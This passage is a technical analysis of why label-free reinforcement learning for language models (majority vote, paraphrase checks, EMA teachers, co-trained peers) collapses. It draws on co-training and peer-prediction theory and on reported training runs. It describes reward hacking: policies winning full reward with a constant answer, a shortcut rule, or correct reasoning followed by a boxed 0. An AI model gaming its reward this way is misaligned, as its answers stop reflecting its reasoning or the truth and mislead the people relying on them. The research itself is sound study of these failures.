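The sign of $D$ depends only on which answer the source favours, and the policy's own probability affects only the size of $D$. Yang and colleagues derive the corresponding equation for GRPO with any odd number of rollouts. With three rollouts, the average push on the logit is $\sqrt2\,D$, so GRPO changes only how fast the logit moves.

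If the policy gives + with the same probability on both wordings, then $p' = p$ and the drift can be compared directly with the self-agreement drift $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$. The ratio is

$$\frac{D}{F} = \frac32 - 2\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2,$$

which is 1.5 near a tie and falls to 1 as the policy becomes certain. A paraphrase check thus sharpens an undecided policy faster than self-agreement does. Under self-agreement, a rollout's own vote always favours its own answer, so only the other two votes carry information about which answer leads. Under a paraphrase check, all three votes carry that information.

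### Where the growth of a common push comes from

Suppose again that half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, with equal confidence, and that both the policy and the source lean the same way on each question. A small common push adds $w$ to all of the policy's logits and $y$ to all of the source's logits. To first order, the average drift becomes

$$\langle D \rangle \approx -a\,w + b\,y,$$

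$$a = 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)p(1-p)\,[2V(p')-1], \qquad b = 12\,p(1-p)\,[p'(1-p')]^2,$$

where $p$ and $p'$ now stand for the probabilities of the leading answer on a typical question.

The term $-aw$ is the policy's response when the labels stay where they are. A push towards + makes the policy more certain on questions that already lean towards +, which weakens their upward drift. It makes the policy less certain on the other questions, which strengthens their downward drift. Both effects oppose the push. The term $+by$ is the response of the labels: if the source also moves towards +, then + wins more votes and the policy receives more reward for it. In this setting, a common push can grow only through the second term. The arrangements differ in how $y$ depends on $w$:

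- Under a paraphrase check, the same weights answer both wordings, so $y = w$.
- A frozen teacher does not move, so $y = 0$.
- An EMA teacher follows with a delay, so $y$ gradually approaches $w$.
- A co-trained peer has a push of its own, which responds in turn to the policy's labels.

The growth rates depend on how strongly the policy favors one answer to each question. The table below gives the rates for a label source that is as confident as the policy, in units of $\eta\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared direction.

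| Arrangement | Growth rate | $p = 0.50$ | $p = 0.62$ | $p = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | $F'$ | +0.125 | +0.096 | −0.041 |
| Paraphrase | $b - a$ | +0.188 | +0.135 | −0.059 |
| Frozen teacher | $-a$ | 0 | −0.021 | −0.068 |
| Peers, both pushed the same way | $b - a$ | +0.188 | +0.135 | −0.059 |
| Peers, pushed in opposite ways | $-(a + b)$ | −0.188 | −0.176 | −0.077 |

### A paraphrase check keeps the instability

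Under a paraphrase check, a common push grows faster than under self-agreement while the questions are undecided, but the unstable window is slightly narrower, with the leading answer's probability below 0.77 instead of 0.79. These changes nearly offset each other. The drift is the same as for self-agreement with five rollouts under REINFORCE, because each rollout in a group of five is scored against four other votes, and four votes with ties broken at random are as informative as three. Ding calculated the growth factor $G$ as 0.426 for that case, compared with 0.514 for three rollouts. If the same critical amplification of about 2.6 applies, the threshold for $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial logit of 0.5 rises from roughly 500 questions to 610.

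Even this modest gain depends on how the network represents paraphrases. The estimate assumes that both wordings of a question share one parameter, $u_i$. If each wording had its own, the paraphrases would double the number of inputs that have to sharpen separately, and the threshold would fall to about 305 original questions. A real network is presumably somewhere between these cases.

The same calculation shows which pushes a paraphrase check suppresses. A change in the weights might move some questions towards + and others towards −, following some feature of the text. Let $c$ be the correlation between its effects on the original questions and on their paraphrases. If this pattern is unrelated to the policy's current answers, its growth rate is

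$$\eta\lambda^2\,(c\,b - a).$$

The push decays when the effect depends entirely on wording ($c = 0$). If the effect instead depends on a feature that rewording preserves, such as the largest number in the question, then $c = 1$ and paraphrasing gives no protection. Between these extremes, the push grows if $c$ exceeds $a/b$, which is 0.13 when the leading answer has a probability of 0.62 and 0.43 when it has 0.70. Because this threshold is low while the questions are undecided, even a weakly preserved pattern can grow then.

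A bias towards one answer always has $c = 1$ because it affects every input alike. This matches the list of policies with full reward, which includes the constant answer however thorough the rewording is. It is also consistent with what happened to Zhang and colleagues' paraphrase version, which collapsed on one of their training sets, though the model was not fitted to that run. Other patterns can grow as well. When Ding blocked the constant answer in a small Transformer, the network learned a different arbitrary rule that used both answers about equally often.

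### A frozen teacher removes it, and a moving teacher delays it

If a frozen teacher leans the same way as the policy, the push decays because the teacher's labels do not change with the policy, leaving only $-a$. Questions on which the teacher leans the other way contribute to growth. If confidence is equal on all questions, the push still decays overall as long as the teacher and policy agree on more than half of them. Growth on the other questions is temporary because the drift carries the policy past the tie and towards the teacher's answer, after which the push decays there too.

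With a frozen teacher, training also maximises a fixed quantity, the average of $\sum_b p_b L_b$ over all questions. The shared direction can temporarily push some questions towards the wrong label, particularly if the teacher gives one answer much more often than the other, but in the model each question's own parameter keeps pulling it back towards the teacher's answer. A run can still stall once the policy is nearly unanimous, as with any outside label.

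For an EMA teacher, let $\kappa = 1 - \alpha$ be the share of the gap that the teacher closes in each step. The two pushes then follow

$$\dot w = \eta\lambda^2(-a\,w + b\,y), \qquad \dot y = \kappa\,(w - y).$$

This pair of equations has a growing solution whenever $b > a$, for any $\kappa$ above 0. An EMA teacher as confident as the policy therefore has the same unstable window as a paraphrase check, and its delay affects only the rate of growth. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an initial logit of 0.5 and Ding's step size of 4, a push grows by a factor of $e$ in about 185 steps under a paraphrase check and about 260 under self-agreement. With an EMA teacher that closes 1% of the gap per step ($\kappa = 0.01$), this takes about 270 steps, almost the same as under self-agreement. At $\kappa = 0.0001$, it takes about 2,500. The slow end of Zhang and colleagues' schedule therefore provides most of the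 protection in this model. The toy model's step counts do not carry over to language-model training.

A delay can prevent collapse altogether if the questions become decided before the push is large enough to flip them. The linear calculation doesn't show whether this happens. The teacher also lags behind the policy in confidence, and its labels remain easy to shift while it is split between two answers. Whether the delay is long enough depends on both $\kappa$ and the length of the run.

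### Two peers pushed in the same direction

Two peer models have independent pushes, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and each model supplies the other's labels. If the pushes point in opposite directions, each model's labels counteract the other's bias, and both pushes decay at the rate $a + b$. This corrective effect is the motivation for co-training. If both models move towards the same answer, their labels reinforce each other's bias, and the common push grows at the rate $b - a$, as it does under a paraphrase check. Random noise nearly always contains some of both, so the opposite part disappears and the common part remains.

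Using different models could still slow the process. Near a tie, the common push grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda_A\lambda_B$, the product of the strengths of the two models' shared directions, so a peer with a weak tendency to move all its answers together would slow both models. Disagreement about individual questions makes the common push grow slightly faster here, because when peers lean in opposite directions on some questions, the term that opposes the push shrinks while the labels respond as strongly as before.

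This calculation builds on a published result for a single question. Yang and colleagues linearise their equations around the point where both peers are undecided and find one growing mode that moves both peers towards the same answer and one decaying mode that moves them apart. This calculation adds the shared parameter, which lets the growing mode act on all questions at once.

### When two peers correct each other

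The main theoretical result of Yang and colleagues, their Theorem 1, describes two peers learning one question. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the models answer it correctly, with all wrong answers combined into one. The models use the same learning rate and the same odd number of rollouts, at least three, and each update takes its average value. The outcome then depends only on the sum of the two starting probabilities:

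- If $p_A + p_B > 1$, both models converge to the correct answer.
- If $p_A + p_B < 1$, both converge to the wrong answer.
- If $p_A + p_B = 1$, both approach a probability of ½.

The two unanimous states are stable, so small disturbances near them die out. The point where both probabilities are ½ is a saddle, which attracts points on the boundary $p_A + p_B = 1$ and repels all other nearby points.

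When the models favour different answers, each pulls the other towards a tie. The proof identifies a quantity that stays constant during this contest. With three rollouts and $s = p(1-p)$, it works out as

$$\left(\frac{1}{s_A} - 2\ln s_A\right) - \left(\frac{1}{s_B} - 2\ln s_B\right).$$

Each bracket has its minimum at $p = ½$ and grows as the model becomes more certain. Because the difference between the brackets cannot change, the model that starts further from ½ stays further from it. The less certain model crosses ½, and then both move towards the same answer. The models therefore settle on the more certain model's answer, whether or not it is right.

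Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two models. One answers correctly with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the other half, and the other has the reverse pattern, so each is right 55% of the time. Trained separately on their own majority votes, both would fall to 50% accuracy, because each would settle on a wrong answer for the questions where it starts at 0.2. Trained as peers, both reach 100%, because their probabilities of a correct answer sum to 1.1 on every question. The conserved quantity implies that the stronger model on a question falls only from 0.90 to 0.86 while the weaker one rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

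Starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 lead to the opposite outcome. They sum to 0.9, so both models converge to the wrong answer. The first model would have reached the correct answer on its own, because 0.6 is above ½, but its peer's wrong labels lower its probability. By the time that probability falls to 0.5, the peer's has risen only to about 0.32, and both then decline. If the models swapped these roles on half of the questions, separate training would again end at 50% accuracy and co-training at 0%.

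The theorem shows that co-training enlarges the set of starting points from which both models become correct and, by symmetry, the set from which both become wrong by the same amount. If all pairs of starting probabilities were equally common, separate training and co-training would both end with an average accuracy of 50%. Co-training does better when correct models tend to be more certain than wrong ones on the questions where they disagree. Combining all wrong answers into one makes the condition for becoming correct stricter than it often is in practice. A correct answer with a probability of 0.3 can still win the vote if the remaining 0.7 is spread over many wrong answers.

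### From one question to a common answer

Theorem 1 treats each question separately, so it cannot describe a strategy of giving every question the same answer. In its wrong state, both models give the same wrong answer to one question, but the theorem does not relate that answer to their answers to other questions. The theorem also assumes that only updates on a question change its two probabilities. In a network with a shared direction, updates on other questions can move these probabilities across the boundary.

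In the example of 0.9 and 0.2, the starting logits are about 2.20 and −1.39, which sum to 0.81. The boundary $p_A + p_B = 1$ corresponds to $z_A + z_B = 0$, so a push of slightly more than 0.41 on each logit towards the wrong answer crosses it. The probabilities then fall to just under 0.86 and 0.14, and both models converge to the wrong answer. Collapse is therefore still possible when every question starts favourably, if both models acquire the same bias before their answers have settled.

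The table below combines the rewards and the dynamics. "Excluded" means a strategy earns less than the highest available reward, even after long training. "Slowed" means it remains a resting point but earns full reward only after the labels follow the policy. "Untouched" means the check gives it full reward without that delay. A new strategy is one that neither the policy nor the source of its labels uses at the start.

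| Strategy | Paraphrase | EMA teacher | Frozen teacher | Co-trained peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New error that changes with the wording | Excluded | Slowed | Excluded | Excluded for one model alone, untouched if both adopt it |
| New constant answer | Untouched | Slowed | Excluded | Excluded for one model alone, untouched if both adopt it |
| New paraphrase-preserved shortcut | Untouched | Slowed | Excluded | Excluded for one model alone, untouched if both adopt it |
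| Stable misconception present from the start | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched if the teacher shares it, otherwise excluded | Excluded if the peer is right and more certain, otherwise untouched |

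## What older theories of agreement without ground truth show

A constant answer gets full reward under a paraphrase check, and two peers can just as easily agree on one. The same loophole appeared long before language models were trained without labels, in classifiers that learned from mostly unlabelled web pages, payments to crowd workers, and image recognition without labels. Theorists in the first two fields worked out what else must be true for agreement to be evidence of accuracy.

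### Two views of one web page

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced co-training as a way to learn when labels are scarce. The task was to recognise course home pages among 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments. Each page had two views, the words on the page and the words in the links pointing to it. Blum and Mitchell trained one classifier on each view, starting from 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the one page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not. Both classifiers then trained on the enlarged set.

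The two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. Most of the gain came from the page classifier, since the link classifier's error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. Labelling every page "not a course page" would have given an error of 22%. These figures are averages over five random splits of one dataset.

The accompanying theory assumes that either view is enough to determine the label and that the views are conditionally independent given the label. Once we know that a page is a course page, the words on it give no further clue to the words in links to it. Any text found on course pages can therefore occur with any link text found for course pages. Two rules that always agree, one for each view, must then give all course pages the same label, and the same holds for all other pages. Even with unlimited data, perfect agreement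 therefore leaves four possible pairs of rules, which Blum and Mitchell list in a footnote: the correct pair, its exact reverse, and two pairs that give every page the same label.

The main theorem rules out collapse through its starting point. It requires a weakly useful predictor on one view, meaning that the pages the predictor marks as positive are positive more often than pages in general. The proof uses the predictor's output as a noisy label for the other view. Let $\alpha$ be the share of positive pages that the predictor labels negative and $\beta$ the share of negative pages that it labels positive. Conditional independence makes these errors look random to the second learner, which can average them out if $\alpha + \beta < 1$ and its type of rule is learnable from randomly corrupted labels.

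Suppose half of all pages are positive, and the predictor marks half of the pages as positive and is correct for 60% of those. Then $\alpha = \beta = 0.4$, and the sum of 0.8 is low enough for the second learner to become as accurate as desired, given enough data. A predictor that marks every page as positive has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, so the sum is 1 and the labels contain no information. Label-free reinforcement learning has no labelled questions, so the pretrained models have to be weakly useful from the start.

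### Disagreement as a bound on error

In 2001, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turned agreement into a measurable guarantee. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be two rules that each read one view and may abstain. Among the examples to which $h_2$ gives label $i$ and on which $h_1$ has an opinion, let $d_i$ be the share to which $h_1$ gives a different label. With conditionally independent views and enough unlabelled data, the bound approaches

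$$\text{error of } h_1 \text{ on class } i \;\le\; \frac{d_i}{1 - 2d_i}, \qquad \text{provided } d_i < \tfrac12 \text{ for every label } i.$$

If $d_i$ is 10%, the error is at most 12.5%. At 20%, the limit is 33%, and at one third or above, the formula allows any error rate. The bound is loose. For example, two rules that are each right 90% of the time on two equally common labels, with independent errors, disagree on 18% of examples. The limit is then 28%, although each rule's true error is 10%. The guarantee also holds only up to a relabelling, because unlabelled data can't distinguish a rule from the same rule with its labels swapped. A few labelled examples can settle which version is right.

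The words "for every label" exclude constant rules. If $h_2$ always returns 0, there are no examples with $h_2 = 1$ from which to estimate $d_1$, so the theorem does not apply. Dasgupta and colleagues explain the intuition using mutual information, the amount that one rule's output reveals about the other's. Under conditional independence, the true label is the only link between the two rules, so any mutual information between them must come through it. Two rules that always return 0 agree completely but have no mutual information, because each output is predictable without the other.

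The bound gives no usable number for a language model. It requires the amount of unlabelled data to be large relative to the number of bits needed to specify the rules. Writing out 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits, so a training set of a few thousand questions is far too small. The theorem's conditions still help us judge which kinds of agreement are informative.

### One model reading two wordings

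Paraphrases violate conditional independence because each question is paired only with a rewording of itself. Even given that the answer is 12, the two texts are still dependent, since they describe the same quantities and often contain the same numbers. In co-training, the many possible pairings connect all the pages of a class, so agreement forces them to share a label. Paraphrase pairs don't connect different questions, so each question can keep its own arbitrary answer, and many policies pass the check as a result. Blum and Mitchell note that in the extreme case of two identical views, unlabelled data may be of no use.

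Later theory replaced independence with a weaker condition called expansion. Roughly, examples already labelled confidently in one view must keep connecting to new examples through the other view. Isolated pairs also fail this condition, unless the network connects questions by generalising from one to another.

The second violation is that the same weights process both wordings. Blum and Mitchell trained separate classifiers, each on only its own view. Suppose a policy answers 80% of two-answer questions correctly in each wording. If its errors on the two wordings were independent, its answers would differ on 32% of the questions and both would be wrong on 4%. If the errors always coincided, the answers would never differ, but both would be wrong on 20%.

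Separate models come closer to the independence the theory requires. Yang and colleagues cite co-training as a precedent for Co-RL. But the models still answer the same underlying question, so any independence has to come from differences in how developers built and trained them. Dasgupta and colleagues considered the independence assumption "at best only approximately true in practice" even for their intended applications.

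### Paying reporters to match

Crowd workers face a similar incentive, with money as the reward. Suppose a website pays two workers whenever their ratings of an item match. Both can earn full pay by rating everything "good" without looking at it. This is an equilibrium, because neither worker can earn more by changing strategy alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that some earlier payment schemes had such equilibria and that constant reports could pay better than honest ones. (This is Anirban Dasgupta, whereas Sanjoy Dasgupta worked on the co-training bound.)

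Their own scheme also compares the workers' ratings of different items. In its simplest form, the score is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{match on the same item}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{match on two different items}].$$

The second term compares one worker's rating of a second item with the other worker's rating of a third. Ratings of unrelated items can match only through chance or habit, so subtracting this term removes that part of the agreement. The table gives expected scores when both workers use the same strategy. The last two rows extend the score from two possible ratings to 100 equally common answers.

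| Strategy of both reporters | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "good" at random 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time, two equally common answers | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Right 80% of the time, 100 answers, scattered errors | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Return the largest number in the question, 100 answers | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

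Suppose there are two possible ratings, each worker is right with probability $p$, and a share $\pi$ of the items are truly good. The expected score for honest work is then $2(2p-1)^2\pi(1-\pi)$. (The printed formula lacks the factor 2, which does not affect the argument.) The score for workers who are right 80% of the time falls from 0.18 when half the items are good to 0.034 when 95% are. The scheme therefore gives only a weak incentive for careful work when nearly all items deserve the same rating.

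Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort with honest reports is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Workers earn just as much if they both reverse all their ratings, an ambiguity co-training shares. Full-effort honest reporting becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each item has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted worker who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. This result does not require identifying the trusted workers. The closest counterpart in model training would be to take a small share of the labels from an accurate source that does not change with the policy.

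Reporters who follow the largest-number rule earn more than honest reporters who are right 80% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, because workers in its model can only report what they observed about the item's true quality, reverse it or ignore it. They cannot base a report on any other feature of the item. Like conditional independence, this restriction makes the truth the only thing that can link two reports. The scheme also keeps the workers' pairings secret to prevent collusion, but two models that train on each other's labels can settle on a common rule through the reward alone.

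### The same deduction in policy training

A language model's reward could include the same deduction, but it would have to differ between rollouts. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so deducting the same amount from every rollout to a question has no effect. One workable form is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \hat a(x)] - q(\mathrm{ans}(y_i)),$$

where $q(b)$ is the share of the other questions whose label is $b$. If the policy and its labels are 0 on every question, each rollout earns $1 - 1 = 0$.

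In the two-answer model, this deduction stops a common push towards one answer from growing. Under a paraphrase check, the push $w$ grows because the labels move with the policy, which adds the term $+by$ to the average drift. But when all the labels shift towards +, $q(+)$ also rises, so the deduction cancels that term to first order. This leaves only $-aw$, the decay rate under a frozen teacher. When the leading answer has probability 0.62, the growth rate changes from +0.135 to −0.021.

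A push that follows a shortcut that survives paraphrasing still grows at a rate of +0.135. It moves some labels towards + and others towards −, so the overall shares stay the same and the deduction does not change. Blocking the constant answer would therefore still allow other arbitrary rules, as happened in Ding's small Transformer.

With two possible answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the benefit of the deduction. Suppose 90% of the labels are +. Without the deduction, a matching rollout earns 1 more than a non-matching one. With it, the difference is 0.2 on questions labelled + and 1.8 on questions labelled −. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales both differences to the same size, so the advantages are the same as without the deduction. Subtracting the mean without dividing preserves the correction. With more than two answers, part of the correction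 can remain after the division, because a group can then contain several different rewards.

### Constant representations in image recognition

Researchers in computer vision faced the constant solution when they trained networks on unlabelled images. SimCLR, a method from 2020, trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers called a representation. The network receives two altered copies of every image, with different crops and colours for example, and training makes their representations more similar. A network that gave every image the same representation would satisfy this aim perfectly. SimCLR therefore also pushes apart the representations of different images, which it uses as negative examples. For a copy with representation $z$, a partner $z^+$ and negative examples $z_k$, the loss is

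$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{s(z, z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z, z^+)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(z, z_k)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is a similarity of at most 1 and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. A batch of 256 images gives each copy 510 negative examples. If all representations are identical, the loss is $\ln 511 \approx 6.24$. If the two copies of an image match but different images have a similarity of 0, the loss at $\tau = 0.1$ is only about 0.02. The negative examples thus put the constant representation far from the minimum, much as the deduction for matches on different items removes the advantage of a constant report.

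BYOL, also from 2020, uses no negative examples. One network, with a small extra component called the predictor, is trained to predict the representation that a second network, the target, gives to the other copy of the image. The target is a moving average of the first network, and no gradient passes through it. A constant representation still minimises this loss, but in practice training usually does not reach it. SimSiam, which followed soon afterwards, dropped the moving average and used the current network as its own target. It still avoided collapse as long as it kept the predictor and blocked the gradient through the target.

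Blocking the gradient is not enough by itself. Without a predictor, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the representations of the two copies, each a single number for simplicity. If training minimises half the squared distance between them twice, treating each in turn as a fixed target, the combined gradient is

$$(z_1 - z_2)\nabla z_1 + (z_2 - z_1)\nabla z_2 = \nabla\, \tfrac12 (z_1 - z_2)^2.$$

This is the gradient of the same distance with nothing blocked, so training can still approach a constant. Likewise, in self-agreement with two answers and three rollouts, treating the label as fixed left the average update unchanged.

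### What Co-rewarding took from vision

Zhang and colleagues modelled the paraphrase version of Co-rewarding on SimCLR and call its principle "contrastive agreement". But the reward depends only on agreement between two wordings of the same question, with no penalty for giving the same answer to different questions. If SimCLR's loss similarly left out negative examples, a constant representation would minimise it.

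The EMA-teacher version of Co-rewarding draws on BYOL and on DINO, a related method from 2021. It adopts the slowly moving target but has no counterpart to BYOL's predictor. DINO also subtracts a running average of the teacher's outputs across images, which stops any single output from dominating. This comes close to a deduction for chance agreement, and Co-rewarding has no such term either. Combining paraphrases with the EMA teacher adds no comparison between different questions. The claim by Zhang and colleagues that the EMA teacher "prevents training collapse" therefore rests on the delay in the labels rather than the form of the reward.

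Negative examples need some adjustment for questions with short answers. Two different photographs should rarely have identical representations, but two different mathematics problems can both have the answer 2. A fixed penalty for every match between questions would therefore penalize correct answers that recur. The peer-prediction deduction mostly avoids this problem because it is smaller for less common answers. If 2% of the labels are 2, a rollout that correctly answers 2 loses only 0.02, but if every label were 2, it would lose the full reward of 1.

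## Training runs rewarded by self-agreement alone

Runs in which the policy labels its own answers have ended in both ways the theory allows. In some, the policy settled on one answer for each question, right or wrong, and in others it settled on a single answer for the whole training set. Shafayat and colleagues observed both outcomes with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in mathematics. They trained it on 16 problems per step with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the mean of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

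### Early gains, then 1 for every problem

The three training sets were 919 problems from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023, 12,000 from the MATH collection, and 17,398 from a harder collection called DAPO. With each set, peak accuracy on held-out competition problems was about double the starting model's. With AIME and MATH, the peak matched that of a run trained on the answer key. With DAPO, it reached 75% of the answer-key run's final accuracy.

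Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then declined, while the labelled run kept improving. As accuracy fell, the self-agreement reward jumped, and so did the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by incoherent text. One problem was to count the perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5, and the answer is 8. The starting model began to work through it, but the collapsed model wrote "espionage" and a boxed 1.

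One pass through DAPO takes 1,087 steps at this batch size, so the decline began about halfway through the first pass. The model had not yet trained on any question twice, so repeated votes on the same question can't explain the decline. Updates from one question must have affected others, as they do through the shared direction in Ding's model.

On MATH, the same model collapsed only after more than two passes. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model from a newer generation, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH, so the difference between the two datasets is not specific to one model.

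### Correct reasoning and a boxed 0

A second case shows the constant answer without the incoherent text. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 physics, chemistry and biology problems. Sixteen rollouts voted on each label, and GRPO trained on the first eight. The set contained only problems that the starting model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, which left out those it always or never got right. Accuracy rose for a while and collapsed after 500 steps. (The paper's general settings specify 496 updates per run, so this run must have been longer than the standard.)

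Rahman and colleagues show two rollouts from step 846. In one, the problem is to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water for a mole fraction of 0.0348. The model correctly calculates 0.2 moles, or 68.4 g, and then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, a constant torque $\tau_0$ turns a wheel against a resistance of $k\omega$, where $\omega$ is the wheel's speed. The model correctly derives a maximum speed of $\tau_0/k$ and again gives 0 as its final answer. Both rollouts received the full reward of 1 because all the other rollouts had also answered 0.

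The model could still solve these problems, but its final answer no longer depended on the solution. To see how training can separate the two, split a rollout into its reasoning $c$ and its final answer $a$:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c).$$

The reward depends only on $a$, and changing the second term is enough to make every answer the same. The reasoning differs between problems, but the final answer always comes right after the instruction to open a box, so updates at that point could add up across questions into a shared direction that leaves the reasoning largely unchanged. Once every rollout boxes 0, the reward stops affecting the reasoning as well. This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured. The reasoning did not survive in the DAPO run, and two rollouts are too few to show how often it did survive.

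Low accuracy after a collapse doesn't prove that a model can no longer solve the problems. A paraphrase check would not have exposed this failure, because the model gave the same boxed 0 to every problem, however it was worded.

The outcome also depended on the starting model. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, improved under majority voting without collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. A related Llama model did improve under majority voting after Rahman and colleagues trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. They attribute the difference to how faithful the model's reasoning is before reinforcement learning begins, meaning whether the reasoning supports the final answer. The boxed 0 is an extreme case of unfaithful reasoning that arose during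 training.

### Rewards that fail without a constant answer

Majority voting is only one of several rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five of them, tuning the settings for each, and found three kinds of failure:

- Majority voting declined gradually, as did self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform. Neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
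- Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short responses. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so at 0.9 per token, 10 tokens have a probability of 0.35 and 100 tokens have one of 0.00003.
- Two rewards for low average entropy produced repetitive text. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, and repeating a predictable phrase lowers the average whether or not the answer is right.

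Majority voting failed more slowly than most methods, but it was still unstable. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the training data.

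### Stable at 128 problems, collapsing at 512

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems while keeping everything else fixed. Each run took 600 steps of 32 problems, so every policy trained on 19,200 problem presentations, and problems in smaller sets were repeated more often.

| Problems in the set | Passes in 600 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
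| 512 | 37.5 | Reward rises, accuracy falls |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward rises, accuracy falls |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward rises, accuracy falls |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward rises, accuracy falls |

They repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds. None of the 32-problem runs collapsed, and all of the 512-problem runs did. All runs had the same number of updates, so longer training cannot explain the difference. Repetition cannot explain it either, since the runs that repeated their problems most were the most stable. The direction of the effect agrees with Ding's critical number of questions, but the experiment included no sizes between 128 and 512, so the threshold is known only roughly.

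They argue that a small set leads to local overfitting, in which the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report a final KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.057 for the 32-problem policy and about twice that for the 512-problem policy. These figures also fit Ding's account.

The threshold varies by model. Shafayat and colleagues trained on 919 AIME problems, well above 512, for ten passes, or about 570 steps, without collapse. Their model had much more mathematical training than Qwen3-1.7B-Base and may have started with more decided answers, which in Ding's model raises the threshold. Under majority voting, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models tested by He and colleagues lasted between 14 and 195 steps before fewer than 1% of their rewards were correct. The models that lasted longer also gained more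 from training on an answer key.

### Unanimous on 30 problems and mostly wrong

A model can avoid collapse and still give wrong answers. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tracked the majority ratio, the share of rollouts that give the most common answer. With majority-vote labels, the ratio rose much faster than with an answer key and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125 but did not fall.

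Accuracy on these problems rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with majority voting and to 62.7% with the answer key. The 62.7% is an upper bound, because that run trained on the answers to its own test. If nearly all rollouts agree and 22% are correct, the model must have settled on a wrong answer to about 23 of the 30 problems. Its answers must have varied across problems, because a single answer repeated for all of them would be right on very few. This is what one would expect from a small set of questions if the model settles on an answer to each one separately.

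Yang, Xia and colleagues regard the rapid rise in agreement as reward hacking and a major reason the training gains so little. That is a fair description of the incentive, but the run still almost tripled the model's accuracy. When Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the same 30 problems, the reward similarly approached its maximum and accuracy stayed high.

### When wrong votes cancel

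Shared weights can also spread correct answers between questions. If training sharpened the answers to each question separately, accuracy could not rise above that of the initial majority votes. But Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that in a run by Zuo and colleagues, the majority votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test improved from 66.4% to 85.2% correct. Some questions must have gained a correct majority they lacked at the start.

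Wilson and colleagues explain this through the combined update from a whole batch of questions. Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the update that the answer key would give and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the one from majority votes on the same rollouts. They write

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp,$$

where $\beta$ measures how much shorter the step becomes and $E_\perp$ is the part that points in an unrelated direction. Only $E_\perp$ misdirects training. Its length relative to $G_{\text{gold}}$ is $R_\perp$, with

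$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them with a wrong label. For a single question, $s_e$ is the typical size of the error and $s_g$ is the typical size of the correct gradient. The coherences $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the correct gradients, respectively, align across questions.

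Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, errors and gradients are equally large, and $\rho_g = 0.022$, the value for Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with a correct majority. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), they cancel as the batch grows, and $R_\perp$ falls from 0.25 with 256 questions to 0.08 with 2,560. If the errors are as coherent as the correct gradients, $R_\perp$ falls only from 0.44 to 0.41 over the same range, and no batch size brings it below 0.40.

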